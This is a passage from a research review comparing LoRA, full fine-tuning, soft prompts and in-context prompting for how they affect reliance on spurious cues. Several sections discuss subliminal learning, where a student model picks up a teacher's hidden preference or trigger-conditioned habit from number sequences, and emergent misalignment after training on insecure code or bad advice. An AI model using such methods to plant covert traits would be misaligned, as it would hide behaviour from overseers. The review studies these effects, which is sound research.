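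Sampling noise helps explain why new examples matter so much. Suppose the teacher's preference raises the probability of some number from 10% to 11%. With 1,000 independent samples, the standard error of the number's frequency is about 0.95 percentage points, nearly as large as the effect. With 25,000, it is about 0.19 points. Repeating the first 1,000 samples 25 times would leave the error at 0.95 points, because the number's frequency would stay the same. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) similarly treats the student's task as recovering a hidden vector from noisy data.

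Rank matters less when the signal is stronger. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues used teachers whose preference came from a trained vector added to their activations instead of from a written instruction. With 10,000 examples, transfer was about the same from rank 1 to rank 256. Full fine-tuning also acquired the preference, less strongly than LoRA for owls and cats and about as strongly for dogs.

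### Is the hidden preference the simpler solution?

Feng and colleagues suggest that regularization favours simple solutions, such as adopting the teacher's preference. A student could instead memorise the numbers, but this solution gets more complicated with every new example. A single shift towards liking cats makes all of the teacher's numbers slightly more likely without becoming more complicated. This resembles the simplicity bias discussed earlier, but here LoRA has the stronger bias.

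The explanation fits the results for rank, penalties and unique data. But there is no independent measure of how simple a preference is for a given student, so "simple" could just mean "easy to transfer under regularization". The explanation does make one testable prediction, which is that a trait that needs several directions in the weights should no longer transfer best at the lowest ranks.

Two experiments with more complex traits give this prediction some support. In the first, the teacher had learned to count how often a letter appears in a text and was correct 93% of the time. Students trained only on its answers to 11,000 ordinary instructions. Their counting improved by about the same amount at every LoRA rank from 1 to 128, and by about half as much after full fine-tuning.

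The second experiment comes closest to testing reliance. Its teacher answered in French when a question contained a female name and in English otherwise. Students learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on 90,740 number sequences. After LoRA training, they answered some questions with female names in French, but almost none with male names or no name. The students had therefore learned to rely on a feature, the presence of a female name, that never appeared in their training data.

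This habit transferred best at ranks 3 to 8, less well at ranks 1 and 2, and even less well at rank 32 and above. Full fine-tuning did not transfer it at any learning rate, even though it matched the teacher on the number sequences as closely as LoRA did, so poor learning of the stated task can't explain the difference. But full fine-tuning was run with only one seed, and transfer was still rising when training ended.

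The teacher's habit needed about three directions by one measure, in line with the prediction. But the teacher's adapter had rank 8, and each experiment used only one teacher, so the best student rank might depend on the teacher's rank instead of the complexity of the trait.

With enough data, a student can pick up a teacher's preference without a concentrated update. A student fully fine-tuned on a million sequences from an owl-loving teacher named the owl in 86% of its answers, and its update was spread over more than 1,900 directions. Keeping only the eight strongest directions in each matrix reduced this to 19%, but scaling those eight up to the size of the whole update restored it to 86%. The eight directions therefore contained the preference but were too small on their own to express it. The same loss of size may explain some of Sun and Troitskii's truncation results.

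### When a penalty keeps fine-tuning narrow

Other experiments found that regularization limits emergent misalignment, an unwanted side effect that GRASP also reduced. Soligo and colleagues (2026) trained models to misbehave only on the training topic by penalizing KL divergence from the original model.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested such a penalty on Qwen2.5-7B with rank-32 LoRA. The table shows the share of misaligned answers in one run per dataset.

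| Training data | Unrelated questions, no penalty | Unrelated questions, KL penalty | Training topic, no penalty | Training topic, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Bad legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Bad security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty cut misalignment by 90% to 92% on unrelated questions, but by only 31% to 62% on the training topic. It also stopped the model from learning a harmless task in which arithmetic symbols had new meanings. Accuracy on that task was at most 1% with the penalty, compared with 30% to 38% without it.

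The two sets of results differ partly because some penalties restrict the weights, while a KL penalty restricts changes in the model's output. According to Soligo and colleagues, as reported by Kaczér and colleagues, broad misalignment needs a smaller weight change than narrow misalignment. If so, a penalty on the weights should favour the broad solution, just as Feng and colleagues' penalties favoured the hidden preference.

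How strongly a KL penalty discourages a behavior also depends on the training data. Kaczér and colleagues measured the divergence on the training examples, where bad advice changes whole answers. A preference for cats changes a number sequence only slightly, so the same penalty might do little to discourage it. Feng and colleagues did not try a KL penalty on number sequences. Measuring the divergence on questions about animals would better test whether a KL penalty can block the preference.

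### Traces of the training topic

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (October 2025) seems to suggest the opposite about LoRA and full fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed that training on one narrow topic changes a model's activations even on unrelated text. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through each model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated the averages into words, or added them to the model's activations while it wrote. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the averages translated into words such as "Culinary", and adding them made the model write about cakes.

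Most of their models used LoRA, so they retrained three small ones with full fine-tuning on three sets of false facts. Both methods left clear traces, but full fine-tuning left slightly stronger ones. In one fully fine-tuned model, Gemma 3 1B, they could read the topic from the activations without subtracting the original model's activations. The comparison didn't measure how well the models learned the facts, so the fully fine-tuned models may also have learned them more thoroughly.

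Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. Every training document is about the same subject, so a constant shift towards that subject lowers the training loss. When they replaced this part of the activations with the corresponding part from the original model, predictions got worse on the training documents in all three models tested, and improved on ordinary text in two of them. Adding one unrelated document for every ten on the subject weakened the traces considerably.

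The two findings need not conflict, because the training signals differ greatly in strength. A document about baking contains thousands of obvious clues to its subject, so a model can easily learn the shift with either method, and full fine-tuning has more freedom to make it large. A number sequence contains only a faint statistical sign of the teacher's preference. With limited data, a fully fine-tuned student can fit the individual sequences without learning the shift they have in common. Feng and colleagues' results with more data and with steered teachers support this explanation, since fully fine-tuned students acquired the preference when the signal was stronger.

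The studies also measure different things, and a trace in the activations need not change the model's answers. Blank and colleagues found that students could learn a teacher's vector without showing any corresponding trait. The difference in measurement can explain only part of the contrast, though, because they also found that students learned such vectors less consistently under full fine-tuning than under LoRA. Minder and colleagues found the word "cat" in the activations of a student trained on numbers from a cat-loving teacher. They did not examine a fully fine-tuned version, so it is unclear whether one that rarely names cats would still have that trace.

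## Learned prompts in text and image classification

If the retained-features hypothesis is right, soft prompts should protect a model from new spurious cues. Lester and colleagues similarly suggested in 2021 that freezing the model makes it harder to memorise particular words and accidental correlations. They tested soft prompts on text from new sources, but most of the evidence on known cues comes from image models, where ordinary prompt tuning often makes the model rely heavily on the cue.

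### Soft prompts on unfamiliar text

Lester and colleagues trained T5 to answer questions from SQuAD, which is based on Wikipedia passages, and tested it without further training on six other question-answering datasets. In *PT-MoE*, Li, Su and Collier (2025) trained a newer model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on several datasets, including SQuAD, and tested it on the same six other datasets. They also tested LoRA. The scores below are F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

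| Test set | T5, full fine-tuning | T5, soft prompt | Llama, full fine-tuning | Llama, LoRA | Llama, soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (used in training) | 94.9 | 94.8 | 78.8 | 69.8 | 72.3 |
| TextbookQA | 54.3 | 66.8 | 52.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 |
| BioASQ | 77.9 | 79.1 | 70.2 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| RACE | 59.8 | 60.7 | 43.4 | 38.0 | 42.1 |
| RelationExtraction | 88.4 | 88.8 | 81.6 | 74.1 | 82.4 |
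| DuoRC | 68.9 | 67.7 | 48.1 | 43.7 | 43.3 |
| DROP | 68.9 | 67.1 | 43.9 | 35.3 | 40.4 |

On T5, the soft prompt did better on four of the six new datasets and led by 2.0 points on average. That lead comes entirely from TextbookQA, where scores also varied most between runs. On the other five datasets, the soft prompt was 0.1 points behind on average.

In a second test, Lester and colleagues trained T5 to recognise duplicate questions in QQP and tested it on MRPC, which asks whether two news sentences are paraphrases. The soft prompt scored 76.3% and full fine-tuning 73.1%. In the other direction, the soft prompt scored 75.4% and full fine-tuning 74.9%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

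The soft prompt's large advantage on TextbookQA did not reappear with Llama, where full fine-tuning beat it on five of the six new datasets. Full fine-tuning led the soft prompt by an average of 8.9 points on the training datasets but by only 2.6 on the new ones. LoRA led the soft prompt by 1.3 points on the training datasets and trailed it by 2.6 on the new ones. The soft prompt's scores therefore fell less when the domain changed, although they started lower than those of full fine-tuning.

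The comparison with LoRA covers only a very small adapter. Li and colleagues gave it about 106,000 trained parameters to keep it close in size to the soft prompt. In this model, that is enough for about rank 1 on two matrices per layer. Soft prompts also lost their advantage in mathematics. After training on GSM8K word problems, the soft prompt scored 7.7 points below LoRA on GSM8K and 11.0 points below it on four other problem sets.

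None of these tests isolates a spurious cue, because a cue can keep working in a new domain. Word overlap, the cue in QQP, can also help identify paraphrases in MRPC's news sentences, so a model that relied heavily on it might transfer well, while one that relied on it less might struggle with the unfamiliar vocabulary. To measure reliance, a test needs examples where the cue predicts the wrong label.

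### Birds, backgrounds and blond hair

Waterbirds and CelebA are two image datasets with such examples. Waterbirds contains photographs of birds pasted onto pictures of water or land. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is the spurious cue. CelebA contains portraits of celebrities, and the task is to say whether the person has blond hair. The spurious cue is gender, because few of the men in the dataset are blond.

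| Waterbirds group | Training images | CelebA group | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | Blond woman | 22,880 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | Blond man | 1,387 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | Non-blond woman | 71,629 |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | Non-blond man | 66,874 |

A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of the Waterbirds training images right. In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on water and on land, so the same classifier would score 50% overall and 0% on waterbirds on land.

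Most of the experiments use CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. It has one encoder that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for text. To classify an image zero-shot (without further training), CLIP compares the image's vector with the vectors of phrases such as "a photo of a waterbird" and picks the closest phrase.

CoOp, the usual form of prompt tuning for CLIP, puts trained vectors in front of the class name and freezes both encoders. A linear probe instead learns a new vector for each class. An adapter is a small network that transforms the encoders' output vectors. It adds far fewer trained weights than the model has, but it is not a LoRA update because it does not change the encoders' weight matrices.

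*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports the results below for two versions of CLIP, the smaller ResNet-50 and the larger ViT-L/14. The three trained methods used plain training, in which every example counts equally and nothing discourages reliance on the cue. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in percent.

| Method | ResNet-50, Waterbirds | ResNet-50, CelebA | ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | ViT-L/14, CelebA |
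|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 54.2 / 92.4 | 55.0 / 88.0 | 26.5 / 88.2 | 27.0 / 85.9 |
| Linear probe | 7.9 / 93.5 | 11.9 / 94.7 | 65.9 / 97.6 | 28.3 / 94.7 |
| Soft prompt | 61.7 / 96.2 | 35.0 / 94.8 | 74.0 / 97.3 | 26.7 / 94.6 |
| Adapter | 61.4 / 96.7 | 60.6 / 94.4 | 79.3 / 97.8 | 54.4 / 94.5 |

The averages reflect the mix of groups in the training data, so they can stay high even when a model fails on a rare group.

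On Waterbirds, prompt tuning raised worst-group accuracy above the zero-shot level but left it 23 to 35 points below average accuracy. On CelebA, prompt tuning lowered worst-group accuracy by 20 points for ResNet-50 and barely changed it for ViT-L/14, while average accuracy rose for both models.

In *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied prompt tuning to four versions of CLIP and two other image-text models. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell in all six models, to between 22.2% and 32.2%. On Waterbirds, it rose in four and fell in two.

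The size of the decline depends on the zero-shot result, which varies greatly between papers. For ViT-L/14 on CelebA, Jiang and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 82.9% before prompt tuning, compared with 27.0% in the table above. The model was the same, so the difference probably comes from the wording of the class descriptions. After prompt tuning, the two figures were close, at 23.9% and 26.7%, so plain training on CelebA removed any advantage from the better wording.

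These results don't reliably rank the methods that keep the encoders frozen. The linear-probe figures are identical to those in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (Zhang and Ré, 2022), so they probably come from that experiment. Zhang and Ré also trained a plain adapter on CelebA with ResNet-50, but its worst-group accuracy was 36.1%, compared with 60.6% in these results. Differences in training and adapter design can evidently matter as much as the choice between a soft prompt and an adapter. Zhu and colleagues also specify a single initial learning rate for all their methods.

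Soft prompts are even harder to compare with methods that change the model's weights. Jiang and colleagues quote worst-group accuracies of 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA for plain full fine-tuning of a ResNet-50 pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection. In *Latent Space Factorization in LoRA* (2025), a vision transformer trained with plain LoRA at rank 16 scored 75.5% and 40.0%. Neither result suggests that changing the weights makes a model rely on the cue more than prompt tuning does. But the base models differed, and none of the papers gives a plain full fine-tuning result for CLIP.

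### Why freezing the encoder is not enough

A soft prompt in CLIP never touches the image encoder, so every image keeps exactly the same vector. Training changes only the vectors for the class descriptions. With two classes, the decision depends on the difference between them,

d = w_waterbird − w_landbird

and CLIP chooses "waterbird" when the product ⟨d, x⟩ with the image vector x is positive.

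Suppose x has two numbers. The first is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the second is 1 for water and −1 for land. A waterbird on land is (1, −1). If d is (2, 1), the product is 1 and the answer is right. If training changes d to (2, 3), the product is −1 and the answer is wrong. The image vector still encodes the bird correctly, but the new prompt gives more weight to the background.

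CLIP represents both cues well before any adaptation. Jiang and colleagues tested ViT-L/14 zero-shot, and its worst-group accuracy was 72.0% for identifying the background and 97.1% for the person's gender. In both datasets, its worst-group accuracy was lower for the core feature, at 43.2% for the type of bird and 82.9% for hair colour. These scores depend on the wording of the descriptions, so they are only a rough measure of what the image vectors contain.

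Plain training also favours prompts that use the gender cue, even when the encoder is frozen, because using gender makes the model more accurate on average. Suppose the hair in a portrait favours "blond" by 10 to 1, before taking account of how common blond hair is. The CelebA training data contain 0.32 blond women for every non-blond woman, but only 0.021 blond men for every non-blond man. Multiplying by these ratios gives odds of 3.2 to 1 in favour of "blond" for a woman and about 5 to 1 against for a man, so a model that uses gender would misclassify a blond man with this hair. A classifier that ignored gender would use the overall ratio of 0.175, which gives odds of 1.75 to 1 in favour for both.

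### Changing the objective instead of the method

If the incentive comes from the training objective, changing the objective should help even when the trained part of the model stays the same. Jiang and colleagues tested this with soft prompts. They first had CLIP guess the background or gender in each training image, which assigned the image to a group. They then gave each image in group g a weight proportional to

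(1/N_g) × exp[η(1 − p_g)]

where N_g is the number of images in the group, p_g is the average probability the model gives to the right label, and η controls how much extra weight difficult groups get. The first factor alone makes each waterbird on land count about 19 times as much as a waterbird on water.

With ViT-L/14, the weighting raised worst-group accuracy from 58.4% to 86.5% on Waterbirds and from 23.9% to 88.4% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell by 0.6 points on Waterbirds and 4.7 points on CelebA. Because the encoder was frozen, it must already have contained enough information about the birds and the hair to reach these accuracies.

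Zhu and colleagues used a different objective and applied it to several methods. They first remove from each image vector the directions that match the class names, then train a classifier on what is left. This classifier depends more on other features, such as the background, so its mistakes help identify images where those features are misleading. They then train a second classifier to predict both the class and whether the first classifier was wrong, correcting for how common each combination is. Finally, they combine the second classifier's outputs for each class.

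This table compares worst-group accuracy with plain training and with the new objective, using CLIP ResNet-50.

| What training changes | Waterbirds, plain | Waterbirds, new objective | CelebA, plain | CelebA, new objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 7.9% | 84.3% | 11.9% | 91.1% |
| Soft prompt | 61.7% | 83.0% | 35.0% | 90.0% |
| Adapter | 61.4% | 78.2% | 60.6% | 91.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | not reported | 83.7% | not reported | 91.8% |

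With the new objective, the four methods are within 6.1 points of one another on Waterbirds and 1.8 on CelebA. The linear probe does about as well as full fine-tuning, though it trains only 4,096 numbers. On these datasets, the objective matters more than the number of trained weights. The improvement came with lower accuracy on common cases, as the soft prompt's average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 96.2% to 87.6%.

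Zhang and Ré had earlier reached a similar conclusion with adapters. A plain adapter learns to move each image vector towards the vector for its class description. Their contrastive adapter also learns to bring together images of the same class that are far apart. For each image that CLIP classifies wrongly zero-shot, they select images of the same class that it gets right, and the closest images from other classes. For one pair from the same class, the extra loss is

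−ln[exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + Σ exp(s₋/τ))]

where s₊ is the similarity within the pair, each s₋ is a similarity to an image from another class, and τ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences.

Suppose an image of a waterbird on land has a similarity of 0.2 to an image of a waterbird on water and 0.8 to an image of a landbird on land. With τ at 0.1 and no other images, the loss is 6.0. If training reverses the two similarities, the loss falls to 0.002. The adapter can reverse them by giving less weight to the background, which the waterbird on land shares with the landbird.

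With ResNet-50, the contrastive adapter raised worst-group accuracy from 36.1% to 90.0% on CelebA and from 60.8% to 83.7% on Waterbirds. The adapter had the same design in both cases, with about 263,000 trained parameters. But Zhang and Ré also changed the mix of training examples so that images CLIP misclassified zero-shot counted as much as the rest.

Another baseline, a linear probe trained on balanced groups, helps separate the effects of the two changes. It uses CLIP's zero-shot mistakes in place of the missing group labels. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was 89.6%, compared with 11.9% for the plain probe, so balancing alone can account for nearly all of the improvement there. On Waterbirds, it reached only 51.3%, well below the contrastive adapter. Some of that gap may come from the adapter being more flexible than a linear probe, rather than from the contrastive loss.

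The contrastive loss did not always help. On a dataset of broad animal categories, where the groups are species with similar numbers of training images, the plain adapter scored 70.7% on the worst group, while the adapter trained with the contrastive loss scored 62.0%.

### Separating features inside a LoRA update

*Latent Space Factorization in LoRA* tries to make LoRA itself more selective. The factorized version replaces LoRA's matrix A with a small encoder that turns a layer's input x into r numbers, z₁. A second encoder produces another set, z₂, and a decoder has to reconstruct x from both. Only z₁ affects the task:

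output = Wx + Bz₁

An extra term in the training loss discourages z₁ and z₂ from storing information in the same region. z₁ is meant to hold the information needed for the task, and z₂ is meant to hold the rest. After training, users can discard the second encoder and the decoder, so the final adapter is almost the same size as an ordinary one (0.731% of the model's weights compared with 0.724%).

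The researchers compared the two versions at rank 16 on a vision transformer. Their third dataset, Animals, has four kinds of animal that usually appear against particular backgrounds. The table gives worst-group accuracy and its reported spread.

| Dataset | Ordinary LoRA | Factorized LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 54.8% ± 8.1 | 62.0% ± 4.8 |
| Waterbirds | 75.5% ± 0.9 | 75.9% ± 3.7 |
| CelebA | 40.0% ± 3.5 | 43.3% ± 6.7 |

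The differences are too small compared with the spread to support the researchers' conclusion that the new version separates core features from spurious ones. Factorized LoRA also raised average accuracy on ordinary image tasks from 87.4% to 89.5%, so any real gain on the worst groups could partly come from learning the tasks better.

The method also cannot distinguish a spurious cue from a core feature if both predict the training labels. On Waterbirds, putting the background into z₁ lowers the task loss, just as putting the bird there does. The objectives of Zhu and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem by giving more weight to examples where the cue is misleading. Ordinary LoRA trained with their weighting would be a useful comparison, but the factorized LoRA experiments did not include it.

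### Planted marks and CLIP's captions

The datasets discussed so far contain cues of fixed strength. Mateos Salles, whose thesis also covers the planted dates, added coloured patches to images from CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The first experiments used only CLIP's image encoder with an ordinary classifier, and trained the model with either LoRA or a linear probe that left the encoder frozen. Each class with patches had its own patch, and the same proportion of images had patches in the training and test sets.

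| Share of images tagged in each affected class | Classes affected | Gap with LoRA, ranks 1 to 64 | Gap with linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 1.5 to 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 75% | 10 | 2.9 to 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 100% | 1 | 9.9 to 10.0 | 3.8 |
| 100% | 5 | 49.9 to 50.0 | 27.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 77.2 to 89.4 | 16.7 |

These figures are the gaps, in percentage points, between accuracy on tagged images and accuracy on clean ones. When only one of ten equal classes has patches, the gap can be at most 10 points, so the LoRA model recognised almost no images of that class once the patch was missing. With all ten classes tagged, clean accuracy at rank 16 was at most 10.6%, about the same as guessing.

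Freezing the encoder did help when every image in the affected classes had a patch. The linear probe's gap was much smaller than LoRA's, which fits the retained-features hypothesis. This advantage disappeared when at least a quarter of the images had no patch, because LoRA then had to learn the objects too.

Mateos Salles concludes that the image encoder is fairly robust unless every image has a patch but, as with the planted dates, a small gap doesn't establish this. With patches on 75% of the images, a gap of 4 points is compatible with a model that always classifies by the patch when there is one and recognises about 95% of images without one. Testing whether the model relies on the patch would require putting one class's patch on another class's images.

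The next experiments used LoRA to adapt the full CLIP model with a contrastive loss that matched each image to a caption such as "An image of a dog". The gaps were mostly below a tenth of a point, even when every image in the tagged class had a patch. Larger patches and a checkerboard pattern made no clear difference. With gaps this small, the model must still have recognised the tagged class without its patch, unlike the LoRA models with an ordinary classifier.

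The proposed explanation is that the captions act as anchors. A patch shifts the image vector in a fixed direction, like a planted token in the projection theory, but the text vector does not change because the caption never mentions the patch. Mateos Salles argues that the contrastive loss penalises any movement of the image vector away from the text vector, including movement caused by the patch.

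This argument is incomplete, because training can also teach the model to move patched images towards the right caption. If only pictures of dogs have a red patch, the model can lower its loss by using the patch to find the caption about dogs. The plain adapters of Zhang and Ré are a counterexample to the general claim. They were trained to match images to fixed text vectors that did not mention gender, with a loss of the same form as a contrastive loss. With ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 74.0% zero-shot to 36.1% with the adapters.

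CLIP's starting point may explain the result better. With captions, CLIP can recognise everyday objects before training, so its loss starts low and learning the patch would reduce it only slightly. An ordinary classifier with new class vectors has to learn every class from the tagged data. To separate the two explanations, researchers could start the ordinary classifier from the caption vectors and train it without the contrastive loss. If it also resisted the patches, the starting point would be enough to explain the result. Repeating the experiment with full fine-tuning, which the thesis did not try on CLIP, would show whether the resistance depends on LoRA.

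## Written instructions and worked examples in the prompt

A written prompt changes no weights, so it cannot add a detector for a new cue. It could still lead a model to use a cue the base model already detects, as soft prompts did with gender in CelebA. Much of the early research on this question focused on one cue, word overlap between two sentences.

### The HANS test for word overlap

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test for models that predict whether one sentence follows from another. "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor" but not from "The actor was paid by the judge". The two longer sentences contain the same words, so a model that answers yes whenever the words overlap gets the first pair right and the second wrong.

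All 30,000 pairs in HANS have this kind of overlap, and the right answer is yes for half of them. A model that relied only on overlap would score 100% on that half and 0% on the other, a group gap of 100 points. Its overall score would be 50%, the same as guessing, so a low overall score can mean either heavy reliance on overlap or little ability to do the task.

Training on MNLI rewards relying on word overlap. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs where overlap gives the right answer and only 261 where it does not. In 133 of those 261, only the first sentence contains a negation, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about words like "not". After fine-tuning on MNLI, BERT was right on almost all the HANS pairs where overlap gives the right answer. It scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, the type on which the 100 copies of BERT later varied widely.

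### Prompts combined with fine-tuning

Some early studies of "prompt-based" models used prompt-based fine-tuning, which changes the weights. Engineers rephrase the task as text with a blank and train the model on a few examples in that form. In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) put the blank between two sentences and had RoBERTa-large fill it with "yes", "maybe" or "no". The model had some success at this before any fine-tuning. The table gives its accuracy on two ordinary datasets, each beside a test in which word overlap between the sentences is often misleading.

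| RoBERTa-large | MNLI | HANS | SNLI | Scramble Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 51.1% | 62.6% | 49.7% | 64.7% |
| Fine-tuned on 512 examples per label | 84.3% | 54.8% | 88.1% | 50.1% |
| Same, with a penalty on weight change | 82.7% | 60.2% | 87.6% | 55.4% |

Fine-tuning made the model much better at the task but worse on the misleading pairs. On the part of HANS that tests overlap most directly, accuracy rose to 100% where overlap points to the right answer and fell below 10% where it points to the wrong one. Before fine-tuning, the model relied less on overlap but was also poor at the task. Its 62.6% accuracy on HANS was only 12.6 points above guessing.

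The penalty adds a multiple of Σ(θ − θ*)² to the training loss, where θ is a weight's current value and θ* is its value in the base model. This recovered 5.4 of the 7.8 points lost on HANS but lowered the MNLI score by 1.6 points. The result supports the retained-features hypothesis, because the model, the examples and the form of the answer were the same. Freezing the lowest 18 of the 24 layers brought the HANS score back to 61.6% but lowered the Scramble Test score further, to 45.3%.

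Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, fine-tuned the same model on 16 MNLI examples per label. It scored 98.7% on the HANS pairs where relying on word overlap gives the right answer and 7.4% on the pairs where it doesn't. The average, about 53%, is close to what Utama and colleagues got with 512 examples per label, so a model can learn to rely on overlap from very little data.

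They also used COPA, where a model chooses the more plausible cause or effect of an event. Some of its cues lie in the answer choices alone, such as a word that is more common in correct answers. With up to 32 training examples, RoBERTa did about equally well on questions with and without those cues. After 100 examples, it scored 84.6% on questions with them and 80.0% on those without. Other cues link the question to the answers. For these, the gap was already 27 points after eight examples (83.0% against 55.7%). Eight examples are hardly enough to learn a new cue, so the base model may have favoured these cues from the start. The questions without them may also be harder, because the researchers identified them as the ones most models got wrong when the answers' words were shuffled.

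### In-context learning against fine-tuning

*Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (Si, Gan and colleagues, 2022) compared GPT-3 with BERT and RoBERTa. GPT-3 was given 16 worked examples in its prompt and its weights stayed fixed, while BERT and RoBERTa were fine-tuned with ordinary supervised training. The PAWS dataset contains pairs of questions that share most of their words but often differ in meaning.

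| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |
| GPT-3, prompted | 77.6% | 75.3% | 83.5% | 73.7% |

Si and colleagues conclude that prompting is more robust, but the HANS figures are weak evidence for this. GPT-3 dropped only 2.3 points between MNLI and HANS, compared with 12.0 for RoBERTa, mostly because GPT-3 did worse on MNLI. RoBERTa still scored higher on HANS. The 34-point difference on PAWS is much stronger evidence, but the models differed in pretraining as well as adaptation, and GPT-3 has about 500 times as many weights as RoBERTa.

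Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, removed most of these differences. They used seven OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion weights, all pretrained on the same text, and gave each method 16 examples from MNLI or from RTE, a smaller dataset for the same task. They repeated this with ten different sets of examples and tested on the word-overlap part of HANS. The table shows how many percentage points ahead fine-tuning was on HANS.

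| Fine-tuned model | Prompted model | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 30 billion | −9 | −7 |
| 6.7 billion | 6.7 billion | +12 | +9 |
| 13 billion | 13 billion | +11 | +8 |
| 30 billion | 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

Prompting did better than fine-tuning in earlier studies, which compared a large prompted model with a small fine-tuned one. When the models are the same size, this advantage disappears or reverses. Results with Pythia models were similar, with fine-tuning ahead by 8 points at 6.9 billion weights and by 6 points at 12 billion.

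These results refute the claim that prompting is generally more robust, but they don't show that it makes models rely more on overlap. Most of the prompted models scored close to 50% on HANS. With examples from MNLI, only the largest model did well, and only in four of ten runs. The smaller models may have learned too little about the task from 16 examples to rely on any particular feature. Separate scores for the two halves of HANS would show whether they relied on overlap.

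Model size also helps explain why Utama and colleagues saw HANS scores fall with more training examples. They used RoBERTa-large, which has only about 350 million weights, and Mosbach and colleagues found that extra examples improved larger models on HANS but left the smallest ones poor. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) measured reliance on overlap with a group gap and found that it falls with model size and training length. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning BERT for more than ten passes through the data, instead of the usual three, significantly improves its HANS score. Mosbach and colleagues used 40 passes, so some of the older results against fine-tuning may come from stopping training early.

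The same study also made a small comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning. With 16 RTE examples, the two methods performed very similarly on both RTE and HANS, which agrees with the tie on CivilComments. But the researchers chose each run's best checkpoint by its HANS score, which could hide a difference in how readily the model learns the cue under each method.

### Sensitivity to the wording of the prompt

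Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Mind the instructions*, found that cues in the examples affected in-context learning much less than they affected fine-tuning. They compared prompted LLaMA and Alpaca models with fine-tuned RoBERTa models on sentence inference, paraphrases and question answering. In their best experiment, they kept the test questions the same and changed only the source of the examples, which was either an ordinary dataset containing the usual cues or one designed to avoid them. The change made a large difference to the fine-tuned models and very little to the prompted ones.

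The test questions were identical, so their difficulty can't explain the result. Model size could still explain it, since the prompted models had 7 to 65 billion weights and RoBERTa has at most about 350 million. The prompted models also had only a few examples to learn a cue from.

Weber and colleagues tried 1,536 combinations of model and prompt design on a difficult three-way inference task. Accuracy ranged from below chance to 67% for the large models. The wording of the instruction that posed the test question mattered most, far more than the number of worked examples or the balance of their labels. Some instructions with similarly high accuracy led to very different answers on individual questions. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions were more consistent.

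The model relies on the instruction's wording, because changing the wording changes the output. A study that uses a single wording is therefore as fragile as one that uses a single training seed. The wording isn't a spurious cue, though, because every test question has the same instruction, so the wording cannot predict which label is right.

Newer models still have this sensitivity. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) searched for system prompts unrelated to the task and found some that matched or beat ordinary task instructions. Their benefits were highly specific to the model and the benchmark.

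### Warning a model about spurious features

A user who suspects a cue can tell the model to ignore it. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested a general warning of this kind on models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. They built their hard set as follows:

1. They ran GPT-4o on 55,911 questions from existing benchmarks and kept the 11,225 it got wrong.
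2. GPT-4o blamed a spurious feature for 1,717 of these errors, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases.
3. For each case, they generated ten new images with the feature and ten without it. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in sunshine and the question is about the weather.
4. They kept the 124 cases where the feature lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max by at least 30 points.

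The model was warned that the image might contain spurious features associated with some of the options. It was instructed to describe those features first and then answer without using them. The table compares this warning with prompts for an answer alone and for step-by-step reasoning.

| Model and prompt | Hard images | Generated images with the feature | Ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answer only | 16.13% | 42.90% | 80.48% |
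| GPT-4o, step by step | 25.00% | 48.39% | 77.74% |
| GPT-4o, warning | 41.94% | 58.06% | 78.55% |
| Llama-3.2-11B, answer only | 35.48% | 29.84% | 69.60% |
| Llama-3.2-11B, warning | 50.00% | 52.50% | 69.35% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, answer only | 37.90% | 41.77% | 70.24% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, warning | 51.61% | 56.94% | 72.18% |

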